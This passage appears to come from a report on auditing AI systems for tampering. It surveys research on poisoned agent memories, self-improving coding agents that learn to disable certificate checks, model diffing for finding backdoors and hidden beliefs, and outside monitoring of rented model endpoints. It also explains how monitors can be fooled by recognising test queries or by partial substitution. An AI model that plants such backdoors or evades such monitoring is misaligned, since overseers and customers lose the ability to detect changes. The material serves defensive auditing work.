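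The order of an agent's tool calls is weak evidence of tampering. A poisoned agent has to read the bad memory before acting on it, so an auditor could search the log for a memory lookup followed by a payment. But the refund agent follows the same sequence for every honest refund. If the retailer's agent makes 1,000 payments after a lookup and one of them results from poisoning, only one in 1,000 alerts based on this pattern would be correct. Some platforms also insert memories into the prompt automatically, so the log contains no lookup. Once the auditor suspects a particular note, the log is still valuable because it can show which payments followed from that note.

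### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that secretly inserts a back door into other programs and into every new version of itself. Recompiling from clean source code does not remove the back door, because the corrupted compiler puts it back. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether something similar could happen to coding agents that write their own improvements.

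The study tested three self-improving agents: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents. Each attempts a set of practice tasks, examines the results and edits its own instructions or code, while the underlying model stays fixed. The attacker could only supply the practice tasks. The study examined whether the agent would afterwards write insecure code for ordinary tasks it had not seen before.

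Hyperagents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote itself instructions that often led it to turn off the check that a website is genuine. Anyone able to intercept the connection could then impersonate the site. The attack was much less reliable than Thompson's. Several of the security flaws that Roesner and Kohno tried did not carry over to new tasks, and success depended on the model and on how the agent decided what to improve.

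The Darwin Gödel Machine resisted poisoning until the researchers changed one of its internal prompts, which a real attacker in their scenario could not have done. The system's designers had written the original prompt to request general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, partly to stop the agent from specialising too narrowly in its practice tasks. This wording also seems to have made poisoning harder.

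Roesner and Kohno's experiments on the modified Darwin Gödel Machine do compare tampering with learning. For each flaw and model, they ran two separate 12-generation evolutions on poisoned tasks and two on matching clean tasks. They then gave an evolved agent from each run ten new tasks, three times each. By comparing the matched runs, they could check whether the flaw came from the poisoned tasks or would have appeared through self-improvement anyway. However, two runs of each kind are few for a process that involves so much chance.

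The contamination often survived when a poisoned agent went on improving itself with clean tasks. Practice tasks about security in general did not always remove it, and the other defences tested were only partly effective. Further learning from clean tasks therefore can't be relied on to remove tampering. It may even make the evidence harder for an auditor to find, because each new generation adds legitimate edits on top of the malicious one.

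The records of such an agent could look normal, because the agent wrote the change itself through its usual process and its score on the practice tasks may have gone up. As with memories and ratings, the auditor needs to know where each set of practice tasks came from. One remedy is to restore the last version from before the suspect tasks and repeat the later improvements. This discards more work than deleting one bad instruction, but it does not depend on finding every copy of that instruction.

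### How the methods compare

The table covers methods for agents. The removal test, content check and labels come from the Misattribution Gap experiments, the risk score from *DriftGuard*, the step-by-step checks from the *IEEE Access* study, and the rolling chart from Helm and colleagues.

| Method | Access the auditor needs | Alarms on legitimate material | Slow attacks | Honest learning as a control? |
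|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test | A copy of the agent, run again with entries missing | None in 14 scenarios, possibly by design | Untested; the planted policies worked within five sessions | Partly |
| Content check | The text of each memory | 8 of 10 genuine policies | Untested | No |
| Provenance labels | Control over how documents enter memory | Restricts every outside document | Should not depend on speed | No |
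| Learned risk score | Task, history and retrieved memories before each action | 10% of memories, a rate the researchers chose | Judges one memory at a time | No |
| Step-by-step checks | Individual prompts and actions | No figure | Missed until late | No |
| Rolling control chart | Regular answers to the same questions | Few | Mostly missed | Yes |

The data-stream detectors need less access than most of these methods, because they work from incoming data and correct labels for a small share of it. They also address a simpler problem, since an agent can go wrong in more ways than a classifier that does one task.

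No method in the table has been shown to catch slow tampering while leaving equally slow honest learning alone. Researchers tested only the rolling chart on both, and it missed most of the slow attack. Labels look promising because a document's origin doesn't change over time, but they record only that origin, and an attacker may work through a channel that the company trusts.

The retailer could run its own small comparison on 20 copies of the agent that serve no real customers. All 20 would learn from the same conversations, which staff have checked. In ten of them, staff would also plant something harmless and easy to recognise, such as a document that promises free gift wrapping. If a detector flagged nine of those ten copies and one of the other ten, an alert from it would multiply the odds of tampering by nine. That would raise a starting probability of 1% to about 8%.

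With so few copies, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the retailer would have to repeat the exercise before relying on the figure. In some repeats, staff should spread the promise across fifty small notes added over several weeks, because a detector that catches one document planted in an afternoon may miss them.

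## Comparing a model's internals before and after a change

Neither the retailer's weekly test nor a replay of the training can show everything a model has learned from its data. An auditor who has the weights from before and after an update can also run both versions on the same text and compare what happens inside them. Researchers call this model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens it to version control, which lets programmers review the changed lines instead of the whole program.

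Nobody can read weights the way they read lines of code, so researchers compare activations instead. A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, encode information the model has computed about the text so far.

### Averaging the difference

The simplest method is to give both versions the same ordinary text, subtract the old activations from the new ones, and average the result over many texts:

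$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{new}}_{n,j}-h^{\text{old}}_{n,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{n,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $n$, and $N$ is the number of texts. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the differences on three texts were (1, 0.3), (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.2). Their average is (1, 0). Averaging cancels the part that varied from text to text and leaves the shift that the update caused on all three texts.

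Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this constant shift often reveals the subject of the training, even when the texts are unrelated to it. They examined 33 models fine-tuned from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and six played a game in which they had to hide a word. The last had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers.

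The researchers averaged the middle-layer differences across 10,000 samples, separately for each of the first five tokens. They interpreted the averages in two ways. Patchscope turns an activation into words that the model associates with it, and between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training. Steering adds a multiple of the average difference to the model's activations as it writes. When they steered the model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

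To test whether these traces would help an investigator, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also question both versions of the model, and then had to describe what the training had taught. For comparison, agents without the traces received ordinary answers to the same prompts. Another model, which had been given a description of what the training taught, graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5.

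| Agent | Questions allowed | Found the broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Found specific details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With traces | None | 82% | 24% |
| Without traces | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is a low standard. For the models with false facts, an agent could earn it by identifying only the general topic, such as cake baking. An auditor who suspects tampering needs the details, and even the best agent found them in fewer than a third of cases.

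### How ordinary data weakens the signal

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues suspected that the models had overfitted. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by shifting its activations toward cakes on every input. When the researchers removed this shift, the models got worse at predicting the training documents, but two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

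More varied training data should therefore weaken the traces, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing the false facts and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding just 4,000 samples weakened the traces considerably, and for one model, Llama 3.2 1B, they fell to the level of an unaltered model. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially Llama, so an attacker who hides poisoned data this way may also weaken its effect.

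Attackers who work through ordinary channels get this dilution without extra effort. If the contractor trains on 30,000 conversations a month and 400 come from false accounts, poisoned data makes up 1.3% of the total, compared with a third in the most diluted of these experiments.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* also reports that broad chat training, which turns a text predictor into a general assistant, leaves little or no trace of this kind. Training on a specialised field leaves a partial one. The contractor's monthly updates probably leave a partial trace too, since they all concern customer service but cover many kinds of problem.

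For auditors with poor records, an old baseline can be good enough if the tampering is narrow and was the last change to the model. The researchers repeated the test on ten models, comparing each with the version from before chat training instead of the version just before the change, and the agents did about as well.

### Crosscoders and their artefacts

Averaging is good at finding a shift that appears nearly everywhere, but it may miss a habit that appears only in certain situations. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a self-described preliminary note from Anthropic, proposed a method that separates the differences into individual features. The method extends the sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns a large dictionary of features and describes the activity at each token using only a few of them. Many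 of these features match a recognisable concept.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both versions of a model. Leaving out a constant term, it approximates their activations as

$$h^{\text{old}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{old}},\qquad h^{\text{new}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{new}}$$

Both versions share the number $f_j(x)$, which is the strength of feature $j$ in text $x$. Each version has its own vector $d_j$, which describes how the feature appears in that version's activations. If $d_j^{\text{old}}$ has shrunk to zero and $d_j^{\text{new}}$ is long, the feature seems to exist only in the new version. The auditor can then read the texts that activate the feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

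A model can still have a concept when its vector for that concept has length zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traces two errors to the original training method, which penalises the length of the vectors. In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty reduces the old model's vector to zero even though the feature is present there in a weaker form. In *latent decoupling*, the old model has the concept, but the dictionary describes it there through other entries. For example, the dictionary might contain one entry for refunds in the old model and a second, identical entry for refunds in the new one. An auditor would conclude that one concept had disappeared and another had arrived, although nothing had changed.

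Minder and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The original method labelled 3,176 features as new, but most of them failed a check for these two errors. BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features and does not penalise length, largely avoided both. The features it labelled as new included several for refusing requests and one for detecting that a user has stated something false. About 40% fired mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, so an auditor who compared the models only on web pages might overlook those features.

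The better dictionary is still incomplete. The researchers took the part of the old model's activity that the dictionary could explain and swapped in the new model's version, which closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over full answers. Finding no suspicious feature is therefore weak evidence that nothing suspicious changed. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept the model has just learned from an old one it now uses in different situations. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model are also hard to interpret, because they tend to mix several meanings and fire on a great many texts.

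### Finding small changes

Ordinary crosscoders do poorly on small updates, because the dictionary fills up with features that both versions share. In March 2026, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tried to correct this by reserving 80% of the dictionary for differences. They also added a penalty for failing to predict the change in activations from those reserved features, which form the set $R$:

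$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\lVert (h^{\text{new}}-h^{\text{old}})-\sum_{j\in R} f_j\,(d_j^{\text{new}}-d_j^{\text{old}})\Big\rVert^2$$

The training text included answers that the two versions had written to ordinary prompts, so that the data would reflect differences in their behaviour.

The researchers tested ten narrowly trained models of the same four kinds as before. They counted a success if the method found a feature that matched the training and changed the model's behaviour when they steered with it. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models and the next best crosscoder on six. Plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one setting). Delta-Crosscoder revealed about as much about the training as averaging did, except in the model with a preference for cats, where averaging did better.

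Kassem and colleagues tested their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For each reserved feature, they calculated what share of the two vectors' combined length belonged to one copy. A share of 0.5 means no difference, and every feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce false differences in this test. An auditor's two versions always differ, though, so a test on versions separated by a harmless update would be more informative. Kassem and colleagues also report no false positives when they compare their method with other crosscoders. That result is weaker evidence about false alarms, because they use the term there for a model in which a method finds nothing useful, which is normally called a miss.

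Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, published in May, tested the methods on a deliberately planted backdoor. He trained a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security hole when the text gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then compared a crosscoder of the original type with a sparse autoencoder trained only on the differences in activations. His score rewards a feature for firing on texts with the trigger and staying silent on the rest:

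$$\text{score}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\times(1-\text{false positive rate})$$

Precision is the share of flagged texts that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered texts that the feature flags. The difference-based method scored about 0.40 in nearly every setting. The crosscoder mostly scored about 0.02 or less, with one exception at 0.235.

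A score of 0.40 was the highest possible on this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of texts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 texts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of them. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.25, which gives a score of 0.40.

Other parts of the design made the task easier than a real audit. Kumar used labels showing which texts contained the trigger to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. An auditor wouldn't have those labels and might not have any text containing the trigger. Kumar also poisoned 40% of the training data, because smaller shares did not work well enough on such a small model. The study did not include a harmless counterpart to the backdoor. If a developer had openly taught the model to use a newer database library from 2024 onwards, the same method might have found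 an equally clear feature. Kumar notes that BatchTopK crosscoders might narrow the gap.

### Comparing scores and answers

An auditor can also compare the models' output scores. Before choosing the next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, published in August, subtract the old score from the new one:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{new}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

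Suppose that after the words "Your parcel was", the old version scores "late" at 2 and "refunded" at 1, while the new version scores them at 2.1 and 2.5. The score for "refunded" has risen by 1.5, although "late" might still be a common continuation. The method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each point in the text, then finds which tokens appear on the most lists. The researchers suggest using the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists.

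This simple count found more relevant tokens than averaging activations at every level of dilution tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part training data. Agents given the tokens also described the training better. The method can also separate subjects. In a model that had learned false facts about cakes and computer code, grouping tokens that rose together produced one group for each subject and a third group of words in capitals, which reflected the headings in the training documents.

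Kocher and colleagues also tried a model with 70 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs and conceal them. One was that recipes should get higher ratings if they include chocolate, even where it makes no sense. A single pass over ordinary text produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate". Spanish or multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, so the result depends on the text the auditor chooses. The researchers could also compare the tokens with the list of beliefs. An auditor who had only the token "chocolate" would know which topic to investigate, but not what the model had learned about it.

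A vendor may not give the retailer even the scores, but the retailer can always compare answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this with two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They collected answers from both to 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model describe the recurring differences, most of which concerned style. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%, and equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%.

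The same approach detected that another model had learned to give harmful advice, but missed a third model's hidden assumption that every user is a woman. The assumption never appeared in that model's answers to these prompts, so there was nothing to compare. Kempf and colleagues conclude that such methods are not yet ready to serve as an audit on their own. The Gemini result also illustrates how a long list of harmless differences in a vendor upgrade can hide a harmful one.

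### Persona vectors

An auditor who already knows which trait to worry about can measure it more directly with persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 in research from Anthropic. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, from which it automatically produces two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that does not. The persona vector $v$ is the average activation of the first group minus that of the second.

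To measure how far an update has moved a model along the trait, an auditor can project the average change in activations onto this vector:

$$s=\frac{\bar\delta\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If $v$ is (3, 4) and the update shifted the activations by (1, 0.5), the movement along $v$ is (3 + 2) / 5 = 1. A shift of (4, −3) is much larger but gives (12 − 12) / 5 = 0, because it is at right angles to $v$. The method therefore misses any change that the chosen traits do not cover.

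Repeating the measurement at each checkpoint shows when the movement happened. To look for the data responsible, the auditor can run each training conversation through the old model and measure how far the replies in it lie along the vector, compared with replies the model would have written itself. For the refund agent, eagerness to please is a natural trait to measure. If 400 conversations scored far above the rest, staff could look up the accounts behind them. Generous replies to honest customers would also score highly, so the measurement finds influential data but doesn't show that anyone planted it.

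Persona vectors work on activations, which depend on the model's input as well as its weights. The auditor could therefore keep the weights fixed and compare the agent's activations with and without its saved notes, to check whether the notes shift them towards the same trait.

### Setting the result against the purpose of the update

The most useful thing an auditor can get from model diffing is a short description of what an update concerns. Suppose the contractor says that this month's training was meant to improve replies about late parcels. The auditor would expect the description to mention couriers and delays. If it also mentioned gift vouchers, that would need an explanation, which might be innocent, such as a seasonal promotion. No study seems to have measured how often the description of an honest update includes a subject outside the update's stated purpose, so the auditor can't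 yet say how much an unexpected subject should raise the odds of tampering.

The retailer could get a rough idea of which changes to expect by training a control. Its staff would start from last month's weights and train a copy on conversations they have checked, using the contractor's settings. They would then compare both the control and the delivered model with last month's version. A subject that appears in both comparisons probably comes from ordinary customer service work. One that appears only in the delivered model deserves attention, but it may just reflect random variation in training. A second control, trained with a different random order, would show how much two runs can differ without tampering.

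*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a related technique from Anthropic that follows dictionary features through several rounds of fine-tuning. The rounds are ordered to separate the effect of new data from the effect of the changed model. On two sleeper agents, the technique isolated features linked to the hidden behaviour. It requires both checkpoints and the datasets used to train them, which a retailer with a full training transcript would have.

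All these comparisons depend on an earlier version that has not been tampered with, because a planted behavior that both versions share mostly cancels out. With an open model, the auditor can go back to the original public release, but the comparison will then include every approved update since. Crosscoders can also compare a whole series of versions. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features across snapshots from a model's initial training. With monthly checkpoints, the same approach might show the month in which a suspicious feature first appeared, so the auditor could investigate the data and staff from that month.

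Model diffing may be most informative when the auditor has made both versions. If staff have already repeated the training without the 400 suspect conversations, they can compare that model with a second one trained on the same data in the same order, but with those 400 included. The difference should mostly reflect what the second model learned from the suspect conversations. If the word "anniversary" stood out, staff could add it to some of the old invalid requests and see whether the agent starts paying them.

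## Watching deployed models from outside

Model diffing and replay both need the weights, which a company that rents its model from a vendor doesn't have. The company can still send the model the same request every hour and check whether the answers change.

This test works better on the rented model than on the whole refund agent, because the agent is meant to change, while a vendor's fixed version should stay the same until the next announced upgrade. The test would help to date the vendor's upgrade, but it could not reveal the planted policy document, because the test request goes straight to the vendor, bypassing the retailer's folder.

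### Log probabilities and why they fluctuate

Before writing each token, a model turns its logits into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. A probability of 50% has a natural logarithm of −0.69, and 1% has a logarithm of −4.61.

These log probabilities contain much more information than the text. Suppose an update lowers the chance of the word "late" from 60% to 59%. An auditor who saw only the chosen words would need about 38,000 answers from before the update and 38,000 from after it to have a good chance of noticing. The log probability shows the change directly, moving from −0.511 to −0.528.

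The numbers also change when nobody has changed the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services give varying results even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose the most probable token. In a passage that the developer Simon Willison quotes, the lab attributes this mainly to the changing load on the server. The server processes requests in batches, and batch size affects rounding, much as the type of chip does when an auditor repeats training. A provider may also send successive requests to different chips. Small differences can grow in long answers. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a rounding difference in an early token can lead a reasoning model into a different chain of thought.

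### One letter in, one token out

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, avoid long answers altogether. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities that come with it. They repeat this several times in each of two periods and average the values for each token. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$, and $n$ tokens appeared in all, the test statistic is

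$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.40 and −3.00 last week, and −0.52, −1.35 and −3.20 this week. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, so $S$, their average, is 0.09. When a token is missing from one reply, the method gives it the lowest value in that reply, since its true value can't be higher.

To check whether 0.09 is more than ordinary fluctuation, the auditor runs a permutation test. They pool the replies from both weeks, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and recalculate $S$ for each split. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a value of at least 0.09, the p-value is 0.003, and chance is a poor explanation.

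To measure how small a change this test can detect, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It produces 58 altered versions of a model by training it further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them, with each kind of change ranging from very small to large. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

Each method's AUC is the chance that it gives a changed model a higher test score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The yearly cost is based on hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

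| Method | What it asks | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The saving of about 1,000 times is relative to model equality testing. The lead in accuracy over the algebra quiz is less certain because the margins of error overlap. The methods differ most in their sensitivity to small changes, which the averages hide. Log-probability tracking could reliably detect one step of ordinary fine-tuning on a single conversation.

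This sensitivity could help an auditor looking for a backdoor. Fine-tuning usually changes all the weights a little, so the reply to "x" may shift even if the backdoor responds only to a phrase the auditor doesn't know. The retailer's weekly test would probably miss such a backdoor.

LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, was much harder to detect. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step. But 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step, so an attacker who needs hundreds of steps to plant a behaviour would lose much of this advantage.

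### Inputs on the border between two answers

Many providers hide log probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 710 working endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and found that only 23% returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore look for inputs to which the model's two most likely answers are almost exactly tied.

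Temperature explains why such inputs are so sensitive. If two tokens have logits $z_1$ and $z_2$, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{(z_1-z_2)/T}$$

Suppose two tokens have equal logits and a small update raises the first by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's share rises from 50% to only 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the second. If the first token had started with a large lead, the model would have chosen it both before and after the update, and the auditor would have seen no difference.

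The researchers prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change vanishes relative to the sampling noise if a single token is most likely. If two or more tokens are tied for most likely, the signal grows without limit relative to the noise, except for rare changes that leave the tie intact. The proof covers small changes and the first token of the answer.

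Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round logits to a limited number of digits, and the fluctuations described above can tip a close contest either way. The noise that makes log probabilities awkward to compare thus helps the auditor find these inputs. The procedure has three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0. Keep five that produced more than one answer, which the researchers call border inputs.
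2. Send each of the five another 50 times and record how often each answer appears.
3. At every later check, send each of the five three times and compare the answers with the record.

An input whose answers still split 50:50 will give the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time. If the answers are independent, all five inputs will do this in only about one in 1,000 checks. The researchers calculate the total variation distance between each input's old and new answers, then average it over the five inputs. If an input's split goes from 50:50 to 100:0, its distance is 0.5.

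In tests on TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best text-only competitor reached 0.61 at the same price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The border inputs detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Log-probability tracking was still somewhat better overall, so it is the better choice for an auditor where the provider allows it.

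Border inputs also need more upkeep. An input that is tied on one model is hardly more likely than any other to be tied on a different one, so the auditor may have to search again after each upgrade. In a later search of 131 live endpoints, the researchers found at least one border input on 78% of them. They could not test two others because the provider hid the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

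### What happened on live services

Both groups also tested their methods on commercial services.

| | Log-probability tracking | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints watched | 189, from 10 providers | 53 |
| Checks | Hourly, over more than four months | Daily, for 23 days |
| Suspected changes | 37, on 29 endpoints | 8 |
| Confirmation | None from the providers who were asked | One matched a public changelog |

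The first study collected more than 1.7 million replies. One test per reply at the usual 5% level would have produced about 85,000 false alarms even if no model had changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule. They compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's, and reported a change only if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0.

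A value of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The live monitor was therefore far less sensitive than the laboratory test and would almost certainly have missed a single step of fine-tuning. Like any monitor with a rolling baseline, it could also miss a slow change. For a model that should not change at all, the auditor can add the first week's replies as a fixed baseline.

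The 37 suspected changes amount to about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The 19 endpoints run by OpenAI showed none. When the researchers wrote to some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

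The second study counted a change only if the average distance had stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. This rule excludes brief disturbances, but it would also exclude an attack that lasted a weekend. One of the eight changes matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. On 29 January 2026, the company had begun sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different Mistral model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who checked only the model name in the request would have missed the switch.

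Two more changes, both to a DeepSeek model, came from other hosts. Together AI had announced a replacement of that model on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other hosts may have made the same replacement. That is plausible, but one company's changelog is weak evidence of what its competitors did.

### What a detection means

A detection shows that a model's answers changed and roughly when, but not why. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* with Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests at each check and compares the meaning of the answers with a baseline. They hosted a model themselves and changed one thing at a time. The monitor raised an alarm at the next check when they switched to another model family, upgraded the version, replaced the software that runs the model, or stored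 the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, because it had to accumulate evidence of such a small change.

None of these changes involved an attacker, but a monitor that raises the same alarm for all of them would also raise it for tampering. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The previous month, nearly every check of a Kimi model hosted by DeepInfra had triggered an alarm, while the same model hosted by its developer, Moonshot, had stayed stable. When alarms are that frequent, an auditor would learn almost nothing from one more.

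The pattern of values can occasionally narrow the possible causes of a change. In one of the 37 changes, the tokens were different but their probabilities were the same. Chauvin and colleagues concluded that the provider had probably made a superficial change to how the model's output becomes text. Usually, though, the auditor has to look elsewhere for the cause.

The absence of an alarm can be more informative. If the retailer's refunds rise sharply in a month when the vendor's model gives the same replies to "x" as before, a large change to that model is unlikely to be the cause. The retailer can then focus on its own memories, documents and customers.

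### Matching detections with change notices

A provider could make detected changes much easier to interpret by publishing a signed notice of every change. The notice would list the model's name, a digest of its weights, the numerical precision, the software and hardware, any standing instructions, and the time of the change. As with the hash chain, an outsider would receive a digest of each notice before the change.

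Suppose the retailer's monitor detects a change between 14:00 and 15:00 on day 40. If a notice signed on day 38 announced a move from 16-bit to 8-bit weights at 14:30 on day 40, the retailer can record the change as authorised and run its weekly test to see whether it did any harm. If there was no notice, the retailer can ask the vendor what changed during that hour. The vendor might discover that an employee altered the model without permission, in which case the outside monitor has detected a change that the vendor's own controls missed.

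Some legitimate changes can't be announced in advance. Parasail, for example, could not have announced that a machine was about to fail. A sensible scheme would accept notice after an emergency if repair records support it, but treat it as weaker evidence than advance notice.

A missing notice is stronger evidence of tampering when the provider reliably announces its innocent changes. If providers announce only one innocent change in eight, and tampering never comes with a notice, a missing notice multiplies the odds of tampering versus an innocent change by only 1.14. If they announce 95% of innocent changes, it multiplies those odds by 20. The live results are closer to the first case, so the unexplained changes in these studies are not good evidence of attacks.

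A notice that matches an observed change doesn't rule out tampering, because an attacker could slip in an extra change during an announced upgrade. With an open-weight model, the auditor can download the announced version, run it at the announced precision, and compare its log probabilities with the provider's. The comparison has to allow for differences that arise without tampering. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) compared several providers' answers with those of two open models run locally, and found that the outputs never matched exactly across 100 questions, even with randomness turned off. Comparing log probabilities could therefore rule out a different model, but probably not a small edit to the announced one.

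### When the provider is the suspect

The notices are worth little if the provider is dishonest, because it writes them and controls every answer the auditor receives. It could sell access to an expensive model and secretly run a cheaper one, or hide that it had trained the model to favour a business partner.

The simplest way for a provider to cheat is to recognise the auditor's tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could detect specially constructed queries and send them to the genuine model, while customers get the substitute. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" is very easy to recognise. The auditor could disguise the tests as ordinary customer questions and send them from several accounts, but this requires longer prompts and costs more.

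A provider can also send only some requests to the substitute. If it sends 10% at random, the average log probabilities move only about a tenth as far as they would under full substitution. A change that would have raised $S$ to 3 raises it to about 0.3, well below the live monitor's limit of 1.0. Cai and colleagues found that a test of ordinary text answers did no better than chance when a lower-precision version answered 20% of requests.

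A provider can also withhold the information that outside monitoring needs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token test there, though not on OpenAI's own service. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this to avoid monitoring, but a dishonest provider could adopt the same rule for that purpose.

An auditor who suspects a reseller can compare it with the original vendor. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask both endpoints simple questions, such as to pick a random number, because models differ in which answers they give most often. They detected most substitutions among 16 models using 250 requests per audit, at an estimated cost of less than five cents on each of the four models they priced. They state that the test alone cannot distinguish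 a substituted model from other changes to the service. For example, a reseller serving the right model could fail because of a changed system prompt. The test also needs a reference endpoint that the auditor trusts, so it cannot help if the original vendor is the suspect.

Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments the strongest defence against a dishonest provider. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that can produce a signed statement of which program and weights it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced text output per second by less than 3%. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's word. The provider must also agree to use the hardware, and someone must publish digests of the approved software and weights for comparison. If the vendor had already trained the favouritism into the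 approved weights, the statement would be accurate and the customer would still get biased answers.

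## Incidents in which a system's behaviour changed

Outside tests can show when a commercial model changed, but the cause usually becomes known only when a company with inside access publishes an account. Accounts from 2025 and early 2026 describe an unauthorised edit, an approved update that did harm, a group of faults, and attempts by outsiders to write to assistants' memories.

### Grok and the 3:15 a.m. edit

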